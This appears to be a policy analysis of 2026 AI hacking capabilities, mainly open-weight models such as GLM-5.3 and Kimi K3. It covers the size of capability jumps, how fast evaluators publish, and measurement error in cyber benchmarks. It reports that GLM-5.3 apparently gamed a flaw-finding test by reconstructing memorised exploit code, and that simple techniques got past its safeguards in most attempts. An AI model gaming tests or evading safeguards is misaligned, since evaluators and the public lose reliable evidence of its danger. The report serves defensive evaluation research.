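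The models may also have seen fixes or even working attacks for the 41 flaws in training, since all the flaws are public. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted in open-source code. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. This makes any score on old flaws doubtful. It affects the step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 less, because the two share a base model and therefore the same memories from pre-training, although post-training could have given GLM-5.3 more memories or taught it to use them better.

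Other tests gave consistent results. Irregular also ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's ability to build complete attacks with that of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic employees wrote the paper, and the company sells a competing closed model, but CAISI's score of 57.2% for Mythos Preview supports the comparison.

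The step looks smaller on a broader measure, Epoch AI's index of about fifteen hacking tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses the index to place Z.ai's GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mythos Preview was only about four months old when GLM-5.3 appeared, so GLM-5.3 falls short of it on this index. GLM-5.3 gained most in exploit-writing, and a tester who averaged over many hacking skills would have seen less of that gain.

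Kimi K3, released between the two GLM models, was a more ordinary advance. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, it beat GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader, by 8 points in July. The best open-weight score rose by another 22 points in August.

### Jumps in closed models

There were two capability steps at least as large among closed models in 2026. The first came in April with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI ranks it among the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began in 2023. The previous best model on The Last Ones, a simulated attack, was Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which completed an average of 16 attack steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, according to Blockport's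 *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*.

Those results were for an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through its development. The news site Yellow reports in *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* that a later checkpoint with the same name completed the attack six times out of ten. The later checkpoint also became the first model to beat Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. Epoch AI attributes much of the public argument over whether Mythos Preview surpassed GPT-5.5 to confusion between the two checkpoints. The early one was about as good as GPT-5.5, and the later one was clearly better.

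The second jump came with GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke into it. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Experts had spent five months building the network, and AISI had expected it to hold for some time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, which makes this the right comparison for open weights, since any user can remove their safeguards.

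When one model fails every task in a test and the next passes them all, the test gives only a lower limit on the size of the step. Tests with a range of difficulties give more information. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two OpenAI models on its multi-stage attacks, where the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On FrontierCyber, where models try to find unknown flaws in real systems, success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the challenges Irregular calls elite.

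The step on the multi-stage attacks multiplies the odds of success by 3.9, close to the GLM step on ExploitBench. On FrontierCyber, the factor ranges from 2.4 on medium challenges to more than 10 on easy ones. So even when a single tester compares the same two models, the size of the step depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

ExploitBench can no longer measure capability steps between the most capable closed models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The original version is still useful for open-weight models, which score far enough below 100% for differences between releases to show.

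### How fast is hacking ability growing?

Testers need to express these steps in months of progress to compare them with a safety margin. Epoch's cyber index does this by fitting a straight line to the best models since early 2025 and measuring how many months ahead of that trend each new model arrives. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

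If the best models of February 2026 were on the trend line, the step to Mythos Preview was nine months of progress in a single release: the two months that had passed plus the seven months by which it was ahead of the trend. An open-weight release with a step that large could exceed the entire six-month margin in the previous section's base case.

The same figures suggest that the best closed models made about 22 months of trend progress in the roughly 15 months from early 2025 to April 2026, or about 1.5 times the trend rate. Setting g to 1.5 cuts the usable lead in the base case from three months to two. If the length of hacking tasks that models complete had been doubling every seven months, as METR found for general tasks, and its growth then sped up by half, it would double roughly every five months. This doubling time is calculated from the growth rate rather than measured, and it is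 probably too short because the period ends with an exceptional model.

### Does general capability move more smoothly?

On a broad index of capability, a new model can appear only to catch up with an existing one even when it brings a new level of danger. Artificial Analysis averages nine tests of economically useful work into one score, and GLM-5.3 gained seven points, from 53 to 60. According to DeepLearning.AI, that put it level with Kimi K3. But on Z.ai's run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%.

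Much of the smoothness comes from averaging. Among the full results in Z.ai's card, the odds of success rose by a factor of 1.4 on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), 2.4 on DeepSWE (software engineering) and 8.2 on Terminal Bench 3.0 (long command-line tasks). The odds for exploit-writing rose by a factor of 3.7, which is within that range, so at least one other skill also improved much faster than the average.

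A model can jump ahead in cyber capability without an unusually large gain in general capability. On Epoch AI's general index, GPT-5 scored about seven points above OpenAI's o3, and in a later edition GPT-5.5 scored about eight points above GPT-5. The first step took OpenAI less than four months and the second about eight, so general progress between those models had, if anything, slowed. GPT-5.5 was still three months ahead of trend on hacking.

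### Are sudden jumps an effect of the scoring?

Researchers have argued since 2022 over whether AI models gain abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples, such as multi-digit arithmetic, in which models scored no better than chance until training reached a certain scale and then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities behaved like that, tests on weaker models would give no warning.

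Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model must give a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 59%, with most of the increase near the end. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, many of the jumps became smooth curves. Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility, but doubted that it explained every case.

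*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) plotted task performance against how well models predict text. On some tasks, models stayed at chance level until their text prediction passed a certain point, even when performance was scored on a continuous scale. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and used this to predict when stronger models would acquire it. This method suits developers better than outsiders because developers have the unfinished models.

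Partial credit gives earlier warning of some attacks. On The Last Ones, a tester who recorded only complete break-ins would have seen no difference between open-weight models until Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts. A month earlier, GLM-5.2 had completed a third of the steps on average. Measuring individual steps can show that a model is getting close while it still rarely completes the attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that passed each one 90% of the time would complete the attack in 3% of attempts, and one that passed each 98% of the time would complete it in 52%.

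An attacker gains little from completing 31 of an attack's 32 steps, so the danger can arrive quickly even when the underlying skill improves slowly. Partial scores measure how much of the attack a model has completed, but the remaining steps may be harder or easier than the earlier ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. This result doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 lacks a hacking skill or loses track of long tasks. If it loses track, better general post-training might be enough for it to finish.

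ExploitBench shows the same problem. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 had a partial-credit score of 32% but achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models achieved it on 20 on average. In the Japanese institute's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 52% and achieved it on seven. Progress from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 was visible, but nobody could have calculated from it that another 20 points would raise the number of complete exploits from zero to seven.

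All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the GLM step, because the score also more than doubled on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit. The change in odds was nearly the same on ExploitGym, which is scored all-or-nothing. Z.ai may well have seen the skill improve gradually over weeks of post-training, but the public received the whole improvement in one release.

### What predicts the size of the next step

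Version numbers are almost useless for judging the size of a capability step. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 more than doubled the exploit score of the previous version, though its version number rose by only 0.1. Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview shared a name, but the later one completed The Last Ones twice as often. Claude Mythos 5, whose name suggests a new generation, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking, according to Epoch AI. A rule that required new tests only for whole-number versions would have skipped GLM-5.3.

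Training compute is a better measure in principle, because more of it generally produces stronger models, but it is hard to decide which compute to count. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share one pre-training run, so a rule based on model size or pre-training compute would have treated them as equally capable. Including post-training compute would have shown some increase. However, the total would still not show which tasks the model was trained on, and a month of training on hacking tasks presumably adds more danger than a month on spreadsheets.

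Epoch's trend line is a reasonable guide to where hacking ability will be in a year, but it predicts individual steps badly. The two releases of April 2026 were three and seven months off the trend. Open-weight models gained 8 points on ExploitBench in one month and 22 in the next. In the GLM case, the most informative clue was what the model was trained to do. Z.ai knew it was rewarding the model for finding flaws, but outsiders usually learn such details only after the model is finished, if at all.

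A safety margin therefore has to allow for an unusually large step. To guarantee even one alarm before a step as large as Mythos Preview's, the margin would have to be twelve months, twice the base-case margin. Nine of those months would cover the step itself, and three would cover the test error assumed in the base case. At the upper end of Epoch's interval for Mythos Preview, the margin would have to be eighteen months.

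## How often do open-weight models ship, and how soon are they tested?

A safety margin gives warning only if testers publish their results on one model before the next one comes out. In 2026 official testers mostly did this, but only weeks before the next release. For four of the five leading open-weight models, they published results when the weights were already available to download.

### Five releases, April to November 2026

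The release date of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the least certain, but the model was out by 24 April, when raesene (2026) added it to *Pentest Tests*, a running log of AI attacks on deliberately misconfigured server clusters. CAISI (2026) evaluated it in April and published the evaluation on 1 May. CAISI (2026) gives 16 June as the release date of GLM-5.2.

The other three models had a period of hosted access before their weights came out. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July and set 27 July as the deadline for releasing the weights, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August and put its weights on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3* by KIberblick, a German AI news site. Moonshot AI promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release that model's weights by 4 November, and UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) confirms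 that they came out in November.

| Model | Hosted access | Weights public | Official hacking result | Days from hosted access to result | Days from weights to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | By 24 April | 1 May (CAISI) | – | At least 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 16 June | 17 July (CAISI) | – | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Due by 27 July | 23 July (UK AISI and CAISI, preliminary) | 7 | 4 days before the deadline |
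| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | 17 September (CAISI) | 34 | 20 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | Due by 4 November | 8 December (UK AISI) | 46 | 34 |

The median delay after the release of the weights is 20 days, a third of the two months assumed in the running case. Other testers' delays were closer to two months. After CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published theirs on 29 September, 32 days after the weights were released. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported Irregular's results on 29 October, and Japan's AI Safety Institute followed a day later, 63 days after the release.

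### How often a new leader appears

Z.ai released GLM-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 about two months apart. The weights of the last two came out 73 days apart. Moonshot AI released the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro about 100 days apart, if it met both of its deadlines.

An attacker can switch developers with a single download. Anyone who ran GLM-5.2 in June could move to K3 in late July, so defenders have to plan for the next strong model from any company. Across the five models, the gaps between weight releases were 53, 41, 32 and 68 days, an average of about seven weeks. K3 arrived between the two GLM models and split Z.ai's 73-day interval into gaps of 41 and 32 days.

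If several developers publish equally often on unrelated schedules, the average gap between releases is one developer's interval divided by the number of developers. Three companies that each publish every three months will together publish about once a month. A release changes what attackers can do only if it raises the best public capability, and all of these releases seem to have done so. GLM-5.2 did better than V4 Pro in UK AISI's tests, and official testers described each later model as the strongest open-weight model at hacking so far or the first to reach a new level.

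The gaps are even shorter when models that did not take the lead are counted. Between 24 April and 16 June, raesene added V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7 Code to the log, all from Chinese developers. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, making five models in under eight weeks. The log is only a rough guide to the pace of releases, because it gives the dates when one tester tested each model, which can be weeks after its release.

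Frequent releases from several companies help defenders in one way, by making it less likely that they get no warning. With progress at 1.5 times the trend rate, the usable lead in the base case is two months. If Moonshot AI were the only developer, with a release every 3.3 months, defenders would get no warning about 39% of the time. If all the developers are treated as one, with a release every 1.6 months, at least one release always falls inside the two-month lead. The average warning is still two months minus the evaluation delay, which averages about 18 days in the table, so roughly six weeks remain.

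### Closed developers ship faster

The closed laboratories release models at least as often. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. That spring, raesene added three Anthropic models in about seven weeks: Claude Opus 4.7 on 20 April, Opus 4.8 on 31 May and Fable 5 on 10 June.

This pace is less of a problem for closed models. Testing can start before release, as it did when UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, and the developer can still restrict the model afterwards.

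Closed releases probably slow the testing of open-weight models, since the same institutes test both. The institutes also have to keep their comparisons current. To say how far behind K3 was, UK AISI and CAISI needed results for the strongest American models with the safeguards switched off.

### How many successors came first?

In the table, one leading model replaces another four times. In one of these cases, users could access the new model before official results on the old one were published. Moonshot AI opened K3 to users on 16 July, a day before CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2. In no case were the new model's weights public before the official result on the old model.

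Suppose each of these results had been an alarm. The time from the official result on one model to the release of the next model's weights would then be the warning time:

| Result on | Next model's weights | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | 46 |
| GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 48 |

The average is 35 days. The board of the company planning the next launch could cancel it in that time, or even in the ten days before K3. Defenders who need six months to repair their systems would have had less than a third of that time, even in the best case.

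Slower testers published their results after a newer model was already available. UK AISI first published results on V4 Pro in July, after GLM-5.2 had overtaken it. Moonshot AI had opened K3.1 Pro to users six days before Irregular published its results on GLM-5.3, and a week before the Japanese institute published its own.

The Japanese institute's earlier work on GLM-5.2 shows how a late result can mislead. According to 日本時事新聞, the institute announced on 2 October that the ability to write advanced attack code had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent when it ran its evaluation. This was a fair reading of GLM-5.2, but by the time of the announcement the weights of GLM-5.3, which writes such code far better, had been public for five weeks, and CAISI's assessment of it had been out for fifteen days. The institute recognised that the gap it had measured might not last and tested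 GLM-5.3 with the same method, but this testing took until 30 October.

### What takes the time

Testers first need suitable access. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 through Moonshot AI's service and ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the company hosted the model. They did not explain further. Testers can avoid this problem by waiting for the weights to be released, but by then the model can no longer be recalled.

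Running the weights independently requires a lot of hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests on a copy that the company hosted itself. That model has 750 billion parameters, and K3.1 Pro has about three trillion. At one byte per parameter, K3.1 Pro's weights alone would need the memory of 22 of the Nvidia H200 chips that CAISI used for V4 Pro. Compression reduces the memory needed, and *GLM-5.3* gives 217 GB as the minimum for that model. If GLM-5.3 is the same size as GLM-5.2, that is a little over two bits per parameter. Compression that severe usually makes a model less accurate, so a tester who relied on it could underestimate what the original model can do.

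Attackers need the same hardware but don't always pay for it. The Japanese institute cites reported cases of attackers installing open-weight models on hijacked cloud systems.

A wrong setting can ruin a test without causing any visible error. CAISI ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends and checked that its copy was working properly by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Such a check is possible only when the developer has published a score.

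Test runs can be quick. In the Japanese institute's tests, GLM-5.3 took about 74 hours to work through ExploitBench, at an estimated cost of $679. That was about three of the 63 days between the release of the weights and the report. Larger tests take longer, but testers can divide the work among many copies of a model. ExploitGym's 869 tasks would take 217 days one after another if each used its full six hours, but a hundred copies could finish them in a little over two days.

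Expert time is harder to increase. The institute's first run on GLM-5.3 produced an implausibly low score, so staff had to find the problem in the logs, change the settings and test two models again. Experts also have to build harder tests when the old ones become too easy. UK AISI tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with stronger security, which may partly explain why this result took longest. Some assessments of biological risk involve human trials, which take longer than any of these automated tests.

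Review before publication adds a further delay. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, but CAISI did not publish it until 17 July. Those nine days were almost a third of the total delay. Without them, the report would have appeared eight days before K3 launched instead of one day after.

### Fast results are often partial

Testers produced the two quickest results in the table by measuring less. The score for V4 Pro on CTF-Archive-Diamond, CAISI's set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, is an estimate from a sample of the tasks. To fill in the rest, CAISI used a statistical method called item response theory, which schools use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

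pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

If evaluators know from other models' results how hard each task is, they can estimate a new model's ability from a sample of the tasks and predict its score on the rest. The prediction will be inaccurate if the new model has unusual strengths, because the formula represents each model's ability as a single number.

For K3, UK AISI and CAISI estimated overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They reported a wider margin of error than for other models, whose estimates drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The time from launch to published assessment was 24 days shorter for K3 than for GLM-5.2, which received a full assessment.

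Under the warning-time formula, at the base-case rate of progress, a quicker test gives more warning if its resolution worsens by less than one month of progress for every month it saves. K3's assessment probably met this condition, since it clearly separated K3 from both GLM-5.2 and the best closed models.

Private testers can be faster still. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported on security evaluations of GLM-5.2 by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep nine days after the model's release, three weeks before CAISI published. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported hacking scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis on 24 October, the day after K3.1 Pro launched. The model scored 64% on the company's index of hacking tests, up from 41% for K3.

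Anyone watching for a large step therefore had a sign of it eleven days before the weights were due. UK AISI's result, 45 days later, was better evidence of what the model could do in an attack on a defended network. A government might reasonably want that evidence before restricting a release, but it came too late to affect this one.

### Shorter testing periods

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI, a closed developer, was giving staff and outside groups days to evaluate its newest models before release, down from months. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. But a person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If that is typical of hard-to-find capabilities, none of the official tests of 2026 allowed enough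 time, since the longest delay in the table, from K3.1 Pro's launch to UK AISI's result, was 46 days.

Unless the developer gives them private access, outsiders can test an open-weight model before its weights are released only during the hosted period. That period was 11 days for K3, 14 for GLM-5.3 and 12 for K3.1 Pro. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 have no separate hosted period on record. Official testers published within the hosted period only once, for K3.

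Axios reported that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, so that it could test the model and strengthen its controls. Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, so the extra work on safeguards achieved little. Outside testing could have been a better use of the time, but CAISI's assessment came out 20 days after the delay ended.

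### Results and models missing from the table

Governments have test results that they don't publish. In July 2026, UK AISI referred to internal evaluations from 2025 in which open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones. Officials may therefore have had some results before the dates in the table, and may have tested models that are missing from it. Such results would help a minister decide whether to restrict a release, but a hospital's security team can act only on what it is told.

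Smaller versions of the leading models are missing too. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) describes one that users had tried as the anonymous model Ox Alpha before Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, identified it. Its weights were public by 27 August, the day before those of the full GLM-5.3. A smaller model is usually weaker, but more people can afford to run it. Versions that other people fine-tune from published weights are even harder to track, because nobody has to announce them.

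The table also omits models from Xiaomi and MiniMax, and Meta's Muse Spark Open, whose evaluation report was due after the weights were released. Adding these models could only shorten the interval between releases. It might also lengthen the typical evaluation delay, since official testers have focused on the leading models.

Biology is the largest gap in the official results. Those in the table mostly concern hacking, and CAISI's broader evaluation of V4 Pro covered general science, not help with biological weapons. One of the main findings on GLM-5.2 is that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. This measures how often the model refuses, which anyone with the weights can change, not how much its answers would help someone make a weapon. The delays of a few weeks for hacking may therefore not hold for biological risks.

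## How finely can dangerous capabilities be measured?

Even a timely test result gives no warning unless the test can distinguish a model near the danger threshold from one well below it. In the warning-time formula, random error (σ) and the elicitation shortfall (b) both reduce the safety margin. The base case assumed that random error reduces it by one month of progress and the shortfall by two. Published results allow a reasonable check of the first figure but only a rough check of the second.

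### Sampling error

Any hacking test is a sample of the tasks an attacker might face. CTF-Archive has 285 challenges, and another 285 of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how widely scores typically scatter for this reason. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the challenges. The formula gives a standard error of 2.9 points, which matches CAISI's published figure. A score falls within two standard errors of its true value about 95% of the time, so GLM-5.2's true score is probably between 34% and 45%.

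When testers compare two models, the uncertainty in both scores affects the difference between them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.4%, with a standard error of 3.0 points. GLM-5.2 scored 9.1 points lower, with a standard error of 2.9 points. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(2.9² + 3.0²) = 4.2 points. Since 9.1 is slightly more than twice 4.2, the difference is probably real, but its true size could be anywhere from 1 to 17 points.

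CAISI's scores allow the same calculation for other pairs:

| Models compared | Test | Difference (points) | Two standard errors | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 over GLM-5.2 | CTF-Archive | 9.1 | 8.3 | Barely |
| Opus 4.8 over GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench | 16.7 | 2.8 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 over Opus 4.8 | CTF-Archive | 22.1 | 8.1 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 over Opus 4.8 | ExploitBench | 2.6 | 3.1 | No |
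| GPT-5.5 over Mythos Preview | CTF-Archive | 4.9 | 7.8 | No |
| Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5 | ExploitBench | 16.5 | 3.1 | Yes |

If testers require an observed difference of at least two standard errors, they will miss a true difference of exactly that size half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it. For testers to detect a true difference four times out of five, it must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 12 points on CTF-Archive and 4 points on ExploitBench.

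A resolution of four points is fine enough for the open-weight releases of 2026. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 by 8 points on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3 beat it by about 30. At the pace of those two steps, four points of progress takes between 10 and 20 days, less than the month assumed in the base case.

However, ExploitBench covers only 41 flaws in one piece of software. UK AISI and CAISI found that the strongest closed models gained full control through about 20 of them, so results must vary a lot from flaw to flaw. A different set of 41 flaws could easily move such a model's score by several points. CAISI's error of about one point is too small to account for this, and probably covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same flaws. That error is useful for comparing models on those 41 flaws, but it is a poor guide to which model is better at writing exploits in general.

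Tests of complete attacks have much larger errors because testers run them only a few times. Kimi K3 completed one such test, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%. Two leading closed models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. Even a gap as large as one against six would arise by chance about 6% of the time between equally good models. The average number of steps completed distinguishes models better than the number of finished attacks.

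Failures are also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails all of n attempts, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At that confidence level, ten failures rule out rates above 26%, and 299 rule out rates above 1%. AISI estimated that one run of The Last Ones with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 299 runs would cost about $14,000, which a government can afford for a model it seriously suspects is dangerous.

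The hardest tasks matter most for raising an alarm, but testers have the fewest of them. AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks, of which only eight were at expert level, so each of those eight counts for 12.5 percentage points of the expert score.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test that every model fails, or that every model passes, can't show whether models are getting closer to a threshold. In the item response model that CAISI uses, the information a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. That product is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.02 when p is 98%. With 285 equally difficult tasks, the standard error on CAISI's capability scale is about 21 points for a model that solves half of them. For a model that solves 98%, it is more than 70 points, nearly as large as the step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 on CyberGym.

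CAISI's three mathematics tests have reached that stage. All five models in its July 2026 report scored at least 95% on each. GLM-5.2 outscored Mythos Preview on one of them, by 97.8% to 95.0%, although it was far behind on software and hacking tests. CAISI has moved two hacking tests, Cybench and CVE-Bench, to a list of "historical" benchmarks, but still uses their results in its trend line.

AISI's expert-level tasks, the hardest of its short hacking tasks, were useful for measuring progress for about a year. No model could complete any of them before April 2025, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), so a policymaker who looked only at the expert score would have seen no progress until then. In April 2026 Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

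Testers can respond by building harder tests before they need them. UK AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks. Neither that model nor Claude Mythos 5 completed the hardest one, so the tests could still measure stronger models.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It has no fixed upper limit in principle, because testers can add longer tasks, but models' time horizons have grown faster than the supply of long tasks. METR (2026) warned in January that the measure "is not precise" and that readers should take its wide error bars literally. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the one for Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

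| Model | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Width of interval in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 10 |

The last column assumes that time horizons double every 3.6 months, the recent pace reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Each interval is wider than the six-month safety margin in the base case.

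Cotra, who works at METR, gives three reasons why the intervals are wide. The test has far fewer long tasks than short ones, and METR often has to guess how long the long ones would take a person. Nearly every task has also become easy for the best models, which makes the intervals "blow up".

Errors in the human times affect every model's estimate. In a March analysis, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noise in those times might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore much better evidence of how fast models are improving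 than of how close any one model is to a fixed threshold.

Measurement error can make it impossible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold such as the one of about two weeks in Bova's simulation. According to Faisal, METR's November 2026 update put GPT-6 Astra at about one working week. If that means 40 hours, an error of up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction would put the true figure anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, a range that includes the 80 hours in two working weeks. The update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is titled in part *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title says that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

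Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A margin set as a number of doublings would represent a larger gain in ability at some points on the scale than at others.

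### How much do testers leave undiscovered?

A precise score on a dangerous-capability test can still understate what a model can do. Bova and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound, since the model can do at least what it did in the test and may have failed other tasks only because of how the testers ran it.

Researchers already knew in 2023 that the elicitation shortfall could be large. Davidson and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), reviewed techniques such as better prompts, access to tools and light fine-tuning, and found that most improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The models they covered are now obsolete, but such techniques still improve scores.

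The simplest way to get better results from a model is to let it work for longer, which an attacker can do with money and no special skill. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI researchers raised the limit on simulated attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and showed no sign of levelling off.

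In Z.ai's ExploitGym results, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks with two hours per task and 130 with six hours, so the extra time multiplied its odds of success by 1.3. The step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 multiplied the odds by about four. At that rate of improvement, tripling the time was worth about two weeks of progress. This is well under the two months assumed for b, but it covers only one source of shortfall.

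Equal token limits also favour closed models in one respect, because open-weight models cost less to run. AISI put the cost of a run of The Last Ones at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 71 attempts is 97%. In an attack on a real company, though, early failures might alert the defenders.

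Test scores also depend on prompts and software. In its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it. When the Japanese institute first ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model scored less than a tenth of what it later scored with corrected settings. Official testers have a few weeks and many models to cover, so someone who knows the model well may find other settings that they never try.

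AISI says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because its staff did not tune their methods to each model, but it gives no figure. CAISI switched off the external safeguards on the closed models but left every model's trained refusals in place, and it tested no versions with those refusals removed. This probably made little difference for exploit-writing, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. It could matter much more in biology, where the model does refuse some requests.

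Anyone can keep improving an open-weight model after its release. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated attacker a computing budget equal to eight hours on one high-end Nvidia chip. The attacker could retry tasks, refine the prompts, change the tools around the model or train it on its own successes. These methods improved the score on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40%, without help from a stronger model. Users of closed models can do some of this too, so better tools don't automatically narrow the difference between open and closed models. But only people with the weights can retrain a model without its developer noticing. A model that has just been through a laboratory's best post-training also has less room to improve.

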